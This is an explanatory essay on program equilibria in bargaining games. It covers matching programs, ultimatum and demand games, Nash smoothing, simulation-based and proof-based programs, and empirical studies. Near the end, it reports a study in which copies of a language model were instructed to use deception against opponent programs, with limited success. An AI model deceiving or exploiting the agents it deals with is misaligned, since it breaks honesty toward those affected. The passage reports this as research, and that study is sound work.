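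Economists have used these equilibria to explain why people who know everything relevant about a bargain still fail to agree. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reviews experiments in which Alvin Roth and his collaborators had pairs of subjects divide 100 lottery tickets. A subject's share of the tickets was their chance of winning a prize, typically $5 for one subject and $20 for the other. Between 8% and 33% of pairs reached no agreement. Two divisions could seem fair, either 50 tickets each or 80 for the $5 subject, which would equalise expected winnings. If both subjects randomise between these divisions, then by the formulas above the $5 subject asks for 80 tickets 60% of the time and the $20 subject asks for 50 tickets 37.5% of the time, so they fail to agree in 22.5% of cases. Crawford says that equilibria of this kind come close to the observed frequencies, though he qualifies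 this because of a later, more comprehensive experiment.

Two matching programs that contain the shares 0.3 and 0.4 give the owners those amounts every time. The owners average the same as in the mixed equilibrium, but bargaining never breaks down and 0.3 of the pie always goes unclaimed. The programs also give each owner a stronger reason not to deviate. In the mixed equilibrium, owner 1 could demand 0.6 every time and still average 0.3, while owner 2's average would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Owner 1 therefore gains nothing by keeping to its equilibrium probabilities, whereas an owner who departs from the matching program loses its whole share.

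### A threat to refuse

In the ultimatum game, owner 1 proposes a split and owner 2 accepts or refuses it. If owner 2 refuses, both get nothing. Suppose owner 2 plans to refuse anything below 0.6 and owner 1 offers 0.6. Neither gains by changing its own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and similar plans support any other exact split.

If owner 1 offers 0.1 anyway, owner 2 must choose between 0.1 and nothing, and it does better to accept. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply from every point the game could reach, including points it will not reach if everyone follows their plans. The only division left is (1, 0). Since owner 2 accepts any positive offer, owner 1 has no reason to offer more than a tiny amount, and in the limit it offers nothing and owner 2 accepts.

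Now let each owner submit a program to play its part. Owner 2's program reads:

```
IF the offer is at least 0.6 THEN accept
ELSE refuse
```

The program refuses an offer of 0.1, and owner 2 has no chance to relent. Owner 1's program can learn this by reading the code before it makes an offer. If it offers the least that the other program will accept, which is 0.6, the outcome is (0.4, 0.6).

Owner 1 can also commit, by submitting a program that offers 0.1 whatever it reads. If owner 2's program accepts offers of 0.1 or more, these two programs are in equilibrium too, and owner 1 gets 0.9. With fixed programs like these, the ultimatum game is very close to the demand game. Owner 1's program keeps x, owner 2's accepts only y or more, and they agree if x + y is at most 1. The only difference is that owner 2 then gets 1 − x, even if that is more than y. The order of moves, which gave owner 1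 the whole pie, no longer matters much, because both owners choose their programs before either program moves.

Matching programs can produce wasteful outcomes here as well. Suppose the shared text makes owner 1's program offer half and owner 2's program accept with probability 0.6, so each owner expects 0.3. If the texts differ, owner 1's program offers nothing and owner 2's program refuses everything. Neither owner can gain by submitting a different text. By adjusting the offer and the probability of acceptance, the owners can reach every point of the triangle, whereas subgame perfection allows only one corner.

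Whether the refusing program helps owner 2 depends on what owner 1 submits. A program that accepts only 0.99 or more earns 0.99 against a program that offers the least the other will accept, and nothing against one that always offers 0.1. The refusing program makes owner 2's threat credible, but owner 1 may already have committed to a program that ignores it.

### An uncertain pie

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, knew that his demand game had too many equilibria to yield a solution, so he proposed to choose among them by their stability. He smoothed the game, so that demands that together slightly exceeded the pie would sometimes succeed, and checked which equilibria remained as the smoothing shrank to zero.

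The smoothing can represent owners who are slightly unsure how large the pie is. Suppose its size lies between 0.9 and 1.1, with 1 the most likely value and the likelihood falling steadily to zero at either end. The usual rules of the demand game then apply to the pie's actual size.

If either owner asks for a little more, the gain and the added risk of breakdown are the same, because both depend only on the total of the two demands. But the owner with the larger demand has more to lose. If the demands are about 0.65 and 0.3, the added risk threatens 0.65 for owner 1 and only 0.3 for owner 2. So if owner 1 is content with its demand, owner 2 wants to ask for more, and if owner 2 is content, owner 1 wants to ask for less. Both can be content only if their demands are equal.

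Let h be the probability that a total demand of t fits, and let r be the rate at which that probability falls as t rises. Owner 1, who demands x, has no reason to change that demand when h = rx, and owner 2, who demands y, has none when h = ry, so x = y. If the pie is between 0.9 and 1.1, each owner demands about 0.461 and bargaining breaks down about 2% of the time. If it is between 0.99 and 1.01, each demands about 0.495. As the uncertainty vanishes, each demand approaches one half. In the only other equilibria, each owner demands more than the pie could ever hold.

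For bargaining problems in general, the demands converge on the outcome with the largest product of gains, which is what the Nash rule picks. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, set out the proof, following the game theorist Eric van Damme. With disagreement at (0, 0), take the pair of demands that maximises

x × y × h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the probability that the demands are compatible. If y stays fixed, x must maximise x × h(x, y), which is owner 1's expected payoff. Owner 1 therefore can't gain by changing its demand, and the same goes for owner 2, so the pair is an equilibrium. The Nash outcome itself fits with certainty, so the maximising pair must have at least as large a product. Once demands outside the feasible set have almost no chance of success, only pairs close to the Nash outcome can meet that condition.

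The mathematics is sound, but its relevance is open to doubt. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa admired the argument but added that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Duman and Trockel object that the result is symmetric because the smoothing is symmetric. They let the two owners' chances of payment fall at different rates when the demands are too large. If h is 0.9, for example, owner 1 might collect with a probability of about 0.93 and owner 2 with about 0.84. This smoothing selects (0.7, 0.3) on the pie, and any other split that gives both owners something has a smoothing that selects it. Their point weakens the claim that the equal split is uniquely stable. It has less force if the smoothing comes from uncertainty about the size of the pie, because then the demands either fit or don't, and both owners always succeed or fail together.

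Even in that story, much depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Nash's demand game and resource-allocation* reports that, when the owners are dividing a single resource, some perturbations support only the Nash outcome and others support every efficient division that gives both owners something. Suppose we change the earlier example so that the pie is equally likely to have any size between 0.9 and 1.1, and the owners demand 0.6 and 0.3, which always fit. If owner 2 asks for 0.01 more, the chance of breakdown rises from 0 to 5%, so it risks losing 0.015 on average to gain 0.01. Owner 1 would lose even more by doing the same. Neither owner therefore changes its demand, and the same holds for any split of 0.9 that gives each owner at least 0.2. With a pie between 0.99 and 1.01, the minimum share falls to 0.02. In the earlier example, the chance of breakdown rose only gradually from zero, so at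 least one owner always gained by going slightly past the safe total.

Programs allow unequal splits even under the smoothing that favours the equal split in ordinary bargaining. In the example where the pie is most likely to be 1, suppose both owners submit a matching program that gives them shares of 0.8 and 0.1, and that demands 1.1 if the other program's text differs from its own. The agreed demands total 0.9, so they always fit. In ordinary bargaining, owner 2 would ask for a little more, since the additional risk to its 0.1 would be tiny. Here, it must submit a different text to do so, and owner 1's program then demands 1.1. The two demands cannot fit, so owner 2 loses its 0.1 for certain. Nash's argument therefore does not apply, because it depends on weighing a small gain against a small risk.

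Every pair of shares that totals at most 0.9 is stable for the same reason. Punishing with a demand of 1, as in the original matching program, makes little difference. The deviating owner would then get something only if the pie were larger than 1, and even the best demand would bring in less than 0.01 on average. As the uncertainty about the pie shrinks, the stable pairs fill the whole triangle again, while the ordinary equilibria approach one half each.

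### Offers and counter-offers

The best-known model that predicts a single division is Ariel Rubinstein's, from 1982. Owner 1 proposes a split. If owner 2 refuses, owner 2 makes a counter-offer in the next round, and they alternate until one accepts. A share received one round later is worth δ times as much, with δ between 0 and 1.

Like the ultimatum game, this game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose that whoever is proposing can expect a share s. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round, which is worth δs today. The proposer must therefore offer δs and can keep 1 − δs. Setting this equal to s gives

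s = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, owner 1 proposes 0.526 for itself and 0.474 for owner 2, and owner 2 accepts at once. As the owners become more patient, both shares approach one half.

That calculation assumes that a proposer's prospects are the same in every round. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that does not need the assumption. Let M be the most that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and m the least. A responder will accept anything above δM, since it can't get more by refusing, so m is at least 1 − δM. A responder can also secure δm by refusing, so M is at most 1 − δm. Together, these bounds imply that m is at least 1/(1 + δ) and M is at most that. Since m can't exceed M, the two are equal, and there is only one equilibrium payoff.

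If the owners differ in patience, the more patient one does better. With discount factors δ₁ and δ₂, owner 1 gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). For δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, that is 0.714.

Binmore and colleagues also consider players who can commit themselves. If player 1 commits to hold out for a share a, player 2 can do no better than commit to hold out for 1 − a, and the two commitments form a Nash equilibrium for any a. They set this possibility aside because, like the economist Thomas Schelling, they doubt that people can bind themselves this way. An opponent can dismiss a "final offer" as bluster unless the person who made it would want to carry it out.

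That doubt does not arise in a program game, because submitted programs are final. The owners have no decisions left to make, so subgame perfection has nothing to exclude. The program "propose 0.8 for owner 1 in every round and refuse anything less" and the program "accept 0.2 or more, and otherwise propose 0.2 for owner 2" are best replies to each other at any level of patience. Delay can also be an equilibrium if both owners submit the same program and it refuses every offer from a program with a different text. If that program rejects all offers until the third round and then splits the pie evenly, each owner gets 0.405 when δ is 0.9, and neither can do better by changing only their own program. Rubinstein's game, unlike those in the earlier theorems, has infinitely many strategies, but Kalai and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend their commitment theorem to infinite strategy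 sets.

The result depends on the owners being unable to replace their programs during the bargaining. If they could do so before every offer and reply, the programs would not bind them, and the argument for 1/(1 + δ) would apply again.

Rubinstein's prediction can fail even without programs. Suppose the owners can divide a dollar only in whole cents and δ is above 0.99. An owner who expects 50 cents and is offered 49 loses less than half a cent by waiting a round, so it does better to refuse. The same is true of any other share, and Binmore and colleagues report that every division then becomes the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. They think this case is unusual because people normally measure money more finely than their own patience, but it would be usual for programs that divide a pie in hundredths and exchange offers within milliseconds.

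### How much prediction survives

Subgame perfection and smoothing had narrowed the prediction in each of these games to one division. With binding programs, the theory again allows every division that gives both owners at least their minimax payoffs. When the owners simply divide a pie, both minimax payoffs are zero, so the theory predicts little beyond the size of the pie.

Higher minimax payoffs rule out some agreements between programs. Suppose that owner 2 can refuse an offer, leave and collect 0.4 elsewhere. In the program game, this rules out every agreement that gives owner 2 less than 0.4, because owner 2 can always submit a program that refuses and leaves. It doesn't decide between the remaining agreements. In Rubinstein's game with δ = 0.9, the same option changes nothing, since owner 2 already gets 0.474 by staying. Binmore and colleagues report that in ordinary bargaining such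 an option matters only when it is worth more than the share that bargaining would give. An option worth 0.6 would leave owner 1 with 0.4.

The ordinary predictions are also less secure than the contrast suggests, because they change with the bargaining procedure. *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020) surveys dozens of procedures, some leading to the Nash rule and others to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the egalitarian rule or something else. In *Nash demand game and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, Anbarci and Boyd change what happens when the players' demands are incompatible. With probability 1 − p the players get nothing, and with probability p one of the two demands, chosen at random, takes effect. The most robust equilibrium is then the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.

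In the plain pie, their change narrows the range of equilibria. Suppose the owners agree on x and 1 − x, and owner 1 considers demanding everything instead. It would get the whole pie with probability p/2 and x with probability p/2, so the split is stable only if x is at least p/(2 − p). The same minimum applies to owner 2's share. With p = 0.6, each owner must get at least 0.43. Matching programs lower this minimum to 0.3, because a deviating owner now faces a demand for the whole pie and can expect only p/2. Programs still allow more splits than ordinary demands do, but settling some disputes at random rules out the most lopsided ones.

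Nash accepted that a theorist must restrict the bargainers' moves, but asked that each bargainer still be able "to utilize all the essential strengths of his position" (quoted by Binmore and colleagues). Whether those strengths include the power to make binding conditional commitments depends on the case. Owners who submit programs have this power by assumption, while people haggling in a market seldom do.

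Kalai and colleagues say their goal is "to map out the mathematical possibilities of commitment devices". They leave open which devices people would find natural to use, and think that question may call for psychology. If the theorem is read as a map of possibilities rather than a forecast, it is not a defect that it does not single out one split.

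## Do the agreements survive when the two programs are written differently?

Agreements that divide the whole pie survive, because an owner can sustain one without reading the other program's code. Agreements that waste some of the pie need each program to check the other, and whether these agreements survive depends on how the programs check. The matching program checks the wording, which is the most fragile method.

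Suppose both owners submit the matching program for (0.7, 0.3), but owner 2 types its share as 0.30. Each program reads a text that differs from its own by one character, so both demand 1 and both owners get nothing, although neither was trying to gain anything. Cooper and colleagues point out that the same thing would happen if two communities each wrote a slightly different version of the program. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between cliques. The paper also discusses giving each program a list of acceptable texts, but an owner can list only the texts it thought of in advance.

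Owners who want an exact split can use constant programs instead, but those can't protect an agreement such as (0.3, 0.3), where either owner could claim the unused part. To sustain a wasteful agreement, a program has to respond to what the other program will do, however that program is written. It can predict this by running the other program or by proving something about its behavior.

### Running the other program

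Two programs that simply run each other never stop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies what that program does. A version for the pie, with the agreement (0.4, 0.4) and ε = 0.1, looks like this:

```
WITH PROBABILITY 0.1
    demand 0.4
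OTHERWISE
    run the other program, with this program as its input
    IF it demands at most 0.4 THEN demand 0.4
    ELSE demand 1
```

If both owners submit such a program, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has a 10% chance of ending the chain by demanding 0.4. The chain therefore stops with probability 1, after nine simulations on average, and it reaches 50 simulations about once in 200 times. The innermost run demands 0.4, which passes the check in the run above it, so that run demands 0.4 too, and so on up to the two submitted programs' actual demands. The programs don't need identical code for this to work. One owner could use a different programming language or set ε to 0.2, and both would still get 0.4.

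The limit of 0.4 in the fifth line is the other owner's agreed share. A limit of 0.6 would also rule out demands that add up to more than the pie, but owner 2 could then claim the unused fifth without penalty.

Exact splits are stable for every ε, because neither program demands less than its owner's agreed share. They are just as stable with constant programs.

Whether a wasteful agreement survives depends on the simulation detecting overclaims. Against the program above, a program that always demands 0.6 succeeds only in the 10% of cases where owner 1's program doesn't run the simulation, so it averages 0.06. Occasional overclaiming is harder to detect, because the simulated run and the run that determines the payoffs are separate random draws.

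Let the agreement be (a, b), and let w = 1 − a − b be the unclaimed part. Owner 2 submits a program that demands b + w with probability q and b otherwise, drawing afresh on each run. Owner 1's program punishes it only if it simulates and the simulated run happens to be greedy, which has probability (1 − ε)q. Owner 2's average payoff is therefore

(1 − (1 − ε)q) × (b + wq).

For small q, owner 2 gains about wq from the extra claim and loses about (1 − ε)qb through punishment. A larger q does no better when that trade is unprofitable, because the remaining term, −(1 − ε)wq², only lowers the payoff. The same calculation applies to owner 1, so the agreement holds exactly when

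w ≤ (1 − ε) × (the smaller of a and b).

For (0.4, 0.4), the condition is 0.2 ≤ 0.4(1 − ε), which holds for every ε up to 0.5. For (0.3, 0.3), the unclaimed part is 0.4, which is more than 0.3, so the agreement fails for every ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, an owner who demands 0.7 in 18% of runs averages 0.312 instead of 0.3, and any gain breaks the equilibrium. Programs of this kind can sustain an equal split only if each share is at least slightly more than a third.

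Running the other program several times would catch more overclaims, but then the process might again never stop. If each run starts two new runs with probability 0.9, the runs multiply faster than they end, and the process stops with probability only 1/9. For the same reason, Oesterheld's program doesn't extend directly to three players, where each program has two others to check.

### Remembering earlier rounds

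Cooper and colleagues get around this by deciding in advance how deep the simulations will go. In the first version of their design, all programs can read the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε and treats that as the number of rounds already played. If the count is zero, it makes its opening demand. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on the same sequence with some numbers removed from the front. Each simulated run counts fewer earlier rounds than the program that started it, so the process has to end. The simulated demands form a history, and the program responds to it as a player in a repeated game would.

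For the pie, the rule could be to demand 0.3 as long as neither program has overclaimed in an earlier round, and 1 otherwise. The owners then face the repeated game from the discussion of trigger strategies, with a discount factor of 1 − ε. In that game (0.3, 0.3) was stable for discount factors of at least 4/7, so here it is stable for ε up to 3/7. A program that overclaims occasionally beat the simpler program, but it fails here because a single overclaim is punished in every later round, and any of those rounds may be the one that counts.

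An owner might still hide an overclaim behind random numbers that only its own program can read. Cooper and colleagues block this by marking any simulated run that reads its private numbers, so that the other programs can punish the reading itself. They prove that, for any number of players, such programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by randomising jointly, as long as every player gets more than its minimax payoff. On the pie, this covers every division that gives both owners something. It also covers giving each owner an even chance of getting an object that they can't cut. The number of simulations grows very quickly with depth, but most are duplicates, so a program that stores its results finishes in a reasonable time.

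The guarantee no longer holds if each program has only its own random numbers. An owner can make an overclaim depend on one random number that stays the same in all the simulations the other program runs. Those simulations show the overclaim either in every round or in none, so the other program catches an overclaim of probability q with probability at most q. On the pie, the earlier condition returns in its loosest form, which requires the unclaimed part to be no larger than the smaller share, so (0.3, 0.3) fails again.

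Cleverer simulations help in some games. Cooper and colleagues describe a trust game where player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 and keeps $2, or keeps all $6. If player 1's program runs player 2's program once before sending the money, player 2 gains by sometimes keeping everything. Doing so with probability 1/4 earns it $2.25 on average, compared with $2 if it always returns $4. If player 1's program runs player 2's program twice and sends the money only when it returns the $4 both times, player 2 no longer gains by sometimes keeping everything. The second run is possible because player 2's program returns the money without needing to check player 1's, so it doesn't start a chain of simulations.

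Both owners of the pie have to check each other, and here no amount of cleverness is enough for (0.3, 0.3). Cooper and colleagues show that any program that learns about others only by running them behaves as if it were at a random time step, from which it can notice only deviations that began at earlier steps. Suppose owner 1 demands 0.7 whenever its program is at step t or later, which happens with probability q. If owner 2's program is past step t with probability p, owner 1 averages at least (1 − p)(0.3 + 0.4q). To keep this at or below 0.3, p has to be at least

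0.4q / (0.3 + 0.4q).

If q is at least 1/4, this makes p at least 1/4 too. If owner 2 instead overclaims, starting one step later, the same calculation shows that owner 1's program must be past that step with probability at least 1/4, and the argument repeats without end. Since q is 1 at the first step, each program would need at least a 1/4 chance of being past any given step, however late, which is impossible for a program that always stops. This proof assumes that programs don't retaliate by never stopping.

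Owners can still average 0.3 each without shared random numbers. In an ordinary randomised equilibrium, each submits a program that ignores the other program and demands 0.3 with probability 3/7 and 0.7 otherwise. Bargaining then breaks down about a third of the time. Simulation can't secure the agreement in which both programs demand 0.3 every time.

The two players dividing the pie hardly lose from this, since both would be better off under some exact split. In other games, the agreements that can't be sustained are the good ones. Cooper and colleagues give an example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with more gets 14, and up to two can do it, while anyone who fails to escape gets nothing. Any two pirates who hire lawyers can force a division that gives everyone 9. Suppose pirate 1 runs off three quarters of the time, and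 each of the others independently notices with probability three quarters. If they respond with lawyers, both have to notice, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they respond by running off too, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66, because the two lowest-numbered pirates get away. Simulating programs can sustain the equal split if they share random numbers, but not otherwise.

### Proving what the other program will do

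A program can also examine the other's code and look for a mathematical proof of what it will demand. Barasz and colleagues study a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. On the pie, the corresponding program for an owner with target x reads:

```
search for a proof that the other program,
   reading this one, demands at most 1 − x
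IF there is one THEN demand x
ELSE demand 1
```

When two such programs meet, program 1 demands its target only if it can prove that program 2 will be modest, and program 2 is modest only if it can prove the same of program 1. It would be consistent for both to find proofs or for neither to find one. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb determines which happens.

Löb's theorem concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so these axioms can express statements such as "program 2 demands 0.3" and "this statement has a proof". The theorem says that if the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. So even a system whose proofs are all sound can prove that conditional only for statements it can prove anyway.

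Take targets of 0.7 and 0.3. Let A be the statement that program 1 demands 0.7 and B the statement that program 2 demands 0.3.

1. If B has a proof, A is true, because program 1 looks for a proof that the other demand is at most 0.3 and will find this one.
2. If A has a proof, B is true, for the same reason.
3. If "A and B" has a proof, then A and B each have a proof, so by the first two steps both are true.
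4. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, since it uses only the two programs' instructions and elementary logic.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".

So the proofs exist, both programs find them, and the owners get 0.7 and 0.3. The argument works for any targets that add up to at most 1. It doesn't depend on the programs having the same text, and Barasz and colleagues note that the programs may be written in different languages or even search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems. They credit the original result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft.

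If the targets are 0.7 and 0.4, both owners get nothing. Program 1 would demand 0.7 only after proving that program 2 demands at most 0.3. Program 2 only ever demands 0.4 or 1, so that statement is false and a sound system can't prove it. Program 1 therefore demands 1, and so does program 2. The programs can read each other's code perfectly and see that their targets conflict, but they have no way to settle the conflict.

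Proof search also sustains wasteful agreements that simulation can't. For (0.3, 0.3), each program would look for a proof that the other demands at most 0.3. Barasz and colleagues' programs don't randomise, but the test also works for programs that do if the proof must cover every random number the other program might draw. If a program demands 0.7 in 18% of runs, no such proof exists, so the other program always demands 1. Simulation can miss the 0.7 demands because it samples only some runs.

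The drawback of relying on proofs is that a program may demand no more than its agreed share without anyone being able to prove it. Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation partly because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. If a proof-searching program can't find a proof about such a network, it demands everything, even if the network would have demanded exactly its agreed share.

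A real program also can't search for proofs forever. Duclaux and colleagues describe the version that later work uses, which looks only for proofs of at most k symbols. Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length, and with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell he showed that two such programs still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma when k is large enough.

The limit on proof length matters when one program's behaviour depends on another search having failed. A proof that no proof of up to k symbols exists may itself need more than k symbols, so a program can miss something true about its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that, for every k, a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates will defect against one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, while the second program cooperates. They fail to cooperate with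 each other even though each would cooperate with many other programs. The proof relies on a symmetry between the two actions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Demands for different shares of a pie don't have this symmetry, so whether the result carries over to them is open.

Programs with fixed targets also take less than they could when the other side asks for little. A proof-searching program with a target of 0.5 will find that "demand 0.1" fits and take 0.5, although 0.9 was available. Barasz and colleagues regard the equivalent behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a flaw, because their first program cooperates even with one that cooperates unconditionally. Their improved program also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with itself and with the first program, but it exploits the unconditional cooperator. When dividing the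 pie, the natural equivalent would check how the other program responds to "demand 1" before claiming the leftover.

### When computing costs something

Both methods take computing time, which doesn't reduce payoffs in the models so far. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Lance Fortnow multiplies each player's payoff by a factor δ for every step its program takes, so a payoff u after t steps is worth δᵗu. He suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for current technology. A program that never stops earns 0, so the model doesn't have to ban infinite loops.

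At that rate, a billion steps reduce the payoff by a thousandth, which is negligible for a short chain of simulations. Searching for a proof by trying every string of 100 binary digits would take more than 10³⁰ steps and use up the entire payoff. Duclaux and colleagues also call this kind of search computationally impractical, and they instead prove what their programs do from outside the programs. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of those proofs, which run to about 159,000 lines and are checked by a separate program. A capable prover may therefore be able to find a proof about another program even when trying every string is not feasible.

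Fortnow's folk theorem covers nearly as much as Kalai and colleagues' theorem. If payoffs are never negative and both players could do better than the worst that a non-randomising opponent can impose, programs can get as close as desired to any jointly randomised outcome that gives each player at least that much, provided δ is close enough to 1. He also applies the method to a game with no ordinary equilibrium. Two players each name a whole number, the larger number wins $100, and a tie splits the money. Any number can be beaten by a larger one, but programs in his model can split the money almost evenly, because each would respond to a deviating program by naming one more than its number.

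The programs in these proofs are still matching programs, apart from a random string that each player fills in. More tolerant designs fit badly with a charge for time, because a program that judges others only by what they do can't require them to keep checking it. Suppose both owners submit the simulating program for (0.4, 0.4). Owner 2 can replace its program with "demand 0.4", which passes the other program's test every time and runs faster. Owner 1 should then demand 0.6, so the agreement doesn't hold. Proof search has the same weakness, since it is easy to prove that "demand 0.4" demands 0.4. Matching programs avoid the problem by treating the faster program as a deviation.

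Fortnow's counterexample to a more general theorem works in a similar way. In that game, one player can never get more than 1 and can get 1 immediately, so it won't spend time reading the other program, and agreements that depend on that reading fail. Exact splits of the pie avoid this problem because constant programs can sustain them and take almost no time to run.

### What researchers have tested

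Three recent papers go beyond complete programs that human researchers wrote for each other. None of them tests a bargaining game, so we can only draw conclusions about dividing the pie from their theorems or by analogy.

Duclaux and colleagues study programs that can only partly see each other's code. They take eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma and give each player a probability distribution over which of the eight it is facing. A program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with. The transparency level t, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of a player's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. For 101 values of t and nine of α, they calculate the equilibria and simulate populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common.

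Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With α = 0.8 and information based on how programs behave, both players defected in every equilibrium at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With α = 0.5 the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 when the information came from similarities in the code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. These thresholds come from one set of eight programs, and the paper gives no reason to expect the same numbers for other sets.

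One of its theorems does apply to the pie. Suppose each player can swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. Then, if nobody randomises, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the base game. For owners who divide a pie in hundredths, those are the exact splits and the breakdown where both demand everything. The wasteful agreements disappear, because an owner could claim more than agreed without its program looking any different.

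*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces program texts with numbers that the players adjust gradually, as people train neural networks. Each player has one number, and the probability that it cooperates depends on its own number plus γ times the other player's. Each player changes its number in whichever direction raises its own payoff. When both start near an even chance of cooperating, they move towards cooperation if γ exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs. In Howard's Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 on average and the other's cooperation raises it by 2, the threshold is 1/2. Simulations of four standard two-action games, each with 20 random starts, matched the threshold formula closely. When players also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other and began with no response, they did not reliably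 learn to cooperate.

If the owners can demand only 0.3 or 0.7 of the pie, and 0.3 counts as cooperating, the same formula gives a threshold of 1/7. Fairly weak coupling is therefore enough to push both owners towards demanding 0.3, which wastes 0.4 of the pie. Mutual restraint is the outcome that players want in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but to divide the whole pie, one owner must demand 0.7 and the other 0.3, or both must demand half if that were allowed.

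Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models read and write the programs. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers replaced the strategies' names with meaningless ones, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that randomise. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

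They then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and lose points when the other takes coins of their colour. They ran each matchup ten times, with ten rounds of writing per run. Before writing a new program, each copy could read its opponent's previous one, so it could revise its choices, unlike a player in a program game. They told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

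The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents. In a population simulated from the average scores, where successful types spread, plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established, depending on the starting mixture. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. By then the models had read the opponent's previous program themselves and wrote their responses to it directly into their next one.

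## Why can programs that read each other still fail to agree?

Programs that read each other can still fail to agree because each owner chooses a program without seeing the other owner's choice. A program can detect from the other's code that their demands will clash, but it can respond only as its owner planned, and the owner may have planned for a different opponent.

There are still strong reasons to expect agreement. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), researchers usually trace failures of cooperation to information problems, where the parties lack relevant facts or have false information, and commitment problems, where they can't make binding promises. A program game seems to have neither problem. Both owners know the size of the pie, each program can read what the other will do, and submission makes every promise and threat binding. Both owners also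 have a reason to avoid a clash. If both programs are about to demand 0.8, the owners will get nothing, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them something.

Discussing conflicts like the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kalai and colleagues write that a rich enough set of voluntary commitment devices "is enough to resolve all such conflicts". *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, makes a similar point about programs that prove things about each other. It adds that as AI agents begin to transact with one another, program games become a natural model of their dealings.

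In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and lack only a way to secure it. When players bargain over how to divide a pie, many outcomes are acceptable, but the players want different ones. A program that predicts a clash therefore still needs an instruction about whether to give way.

### Breakdown as an equilibrium

Programs can fail to agree without any mistake. In the simplest case, both programs always demand 1. The theorem by Duclaux and colleagues on constant programs implies that this is an equilibrium, although both owners get nothing.

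Neither owner would lose anything by leaving this equilibrium, since no payoff is below 0. An owner who sees even a slight chance that the other program will leave some of the pie has a reason to try a smaller demand. The equilibrium is therefore fragile, but "demand 1" is hard to rule out altogether, because no replacement does at least as well against every possible opponent. For example, a program that demands 0.7 against "demand 0.3" and 1 against everything else does better than "demand 1" against "demand 0.3". But another program might demand 0 against "demand 1" and 1 against any other text. The owner of "demand 1" would then get the whole pie, and the owner of the more flexible program would get nothing.

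*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) models players who can commit to demands at a cost and who lose the surplus if their commitments are incompatible. In every Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, players never commit to anything other than the entire surplus. When the game is repeated and each agreement shapes the status quo for later bargaining, there are equilibria in which patient players with small commitment costs make fair demands in almost every round. This restraint is not available to two owners who submit programs to divide a single surplus, because they have no later rounds.

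### Matching programs with different splits

Bargaining can also fail when both owners want an agreement but aim for different ones. Let text A be the matching program that gives owner 1 a share of 0.7 and owner 2 a share of 0.3, and text B the one that reverses the shares. If owner 1 submits A and owner 2 submits B, each program reads a text that differs from its own, so both demand 1 and both owners get nothing. Proof-searching programs with incompatible targets fail in the same way.

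| | Owner 2 submits A | Owner 2 submits B |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 submits A** | 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0 |
| **Owner 1 submits B** | 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.7 |

The pair (A, B) is not an equilibrium. If owner 1 had known that owner 2 would submit B, it could have submitted B too and received 0.3. B shares the pie only with an exact copy of itself, and A can't rewrite its own text once it has been submitted. Adding a line to A that accepts 0.3 from B wouldn't have helped either, because the amended text would still not be B.

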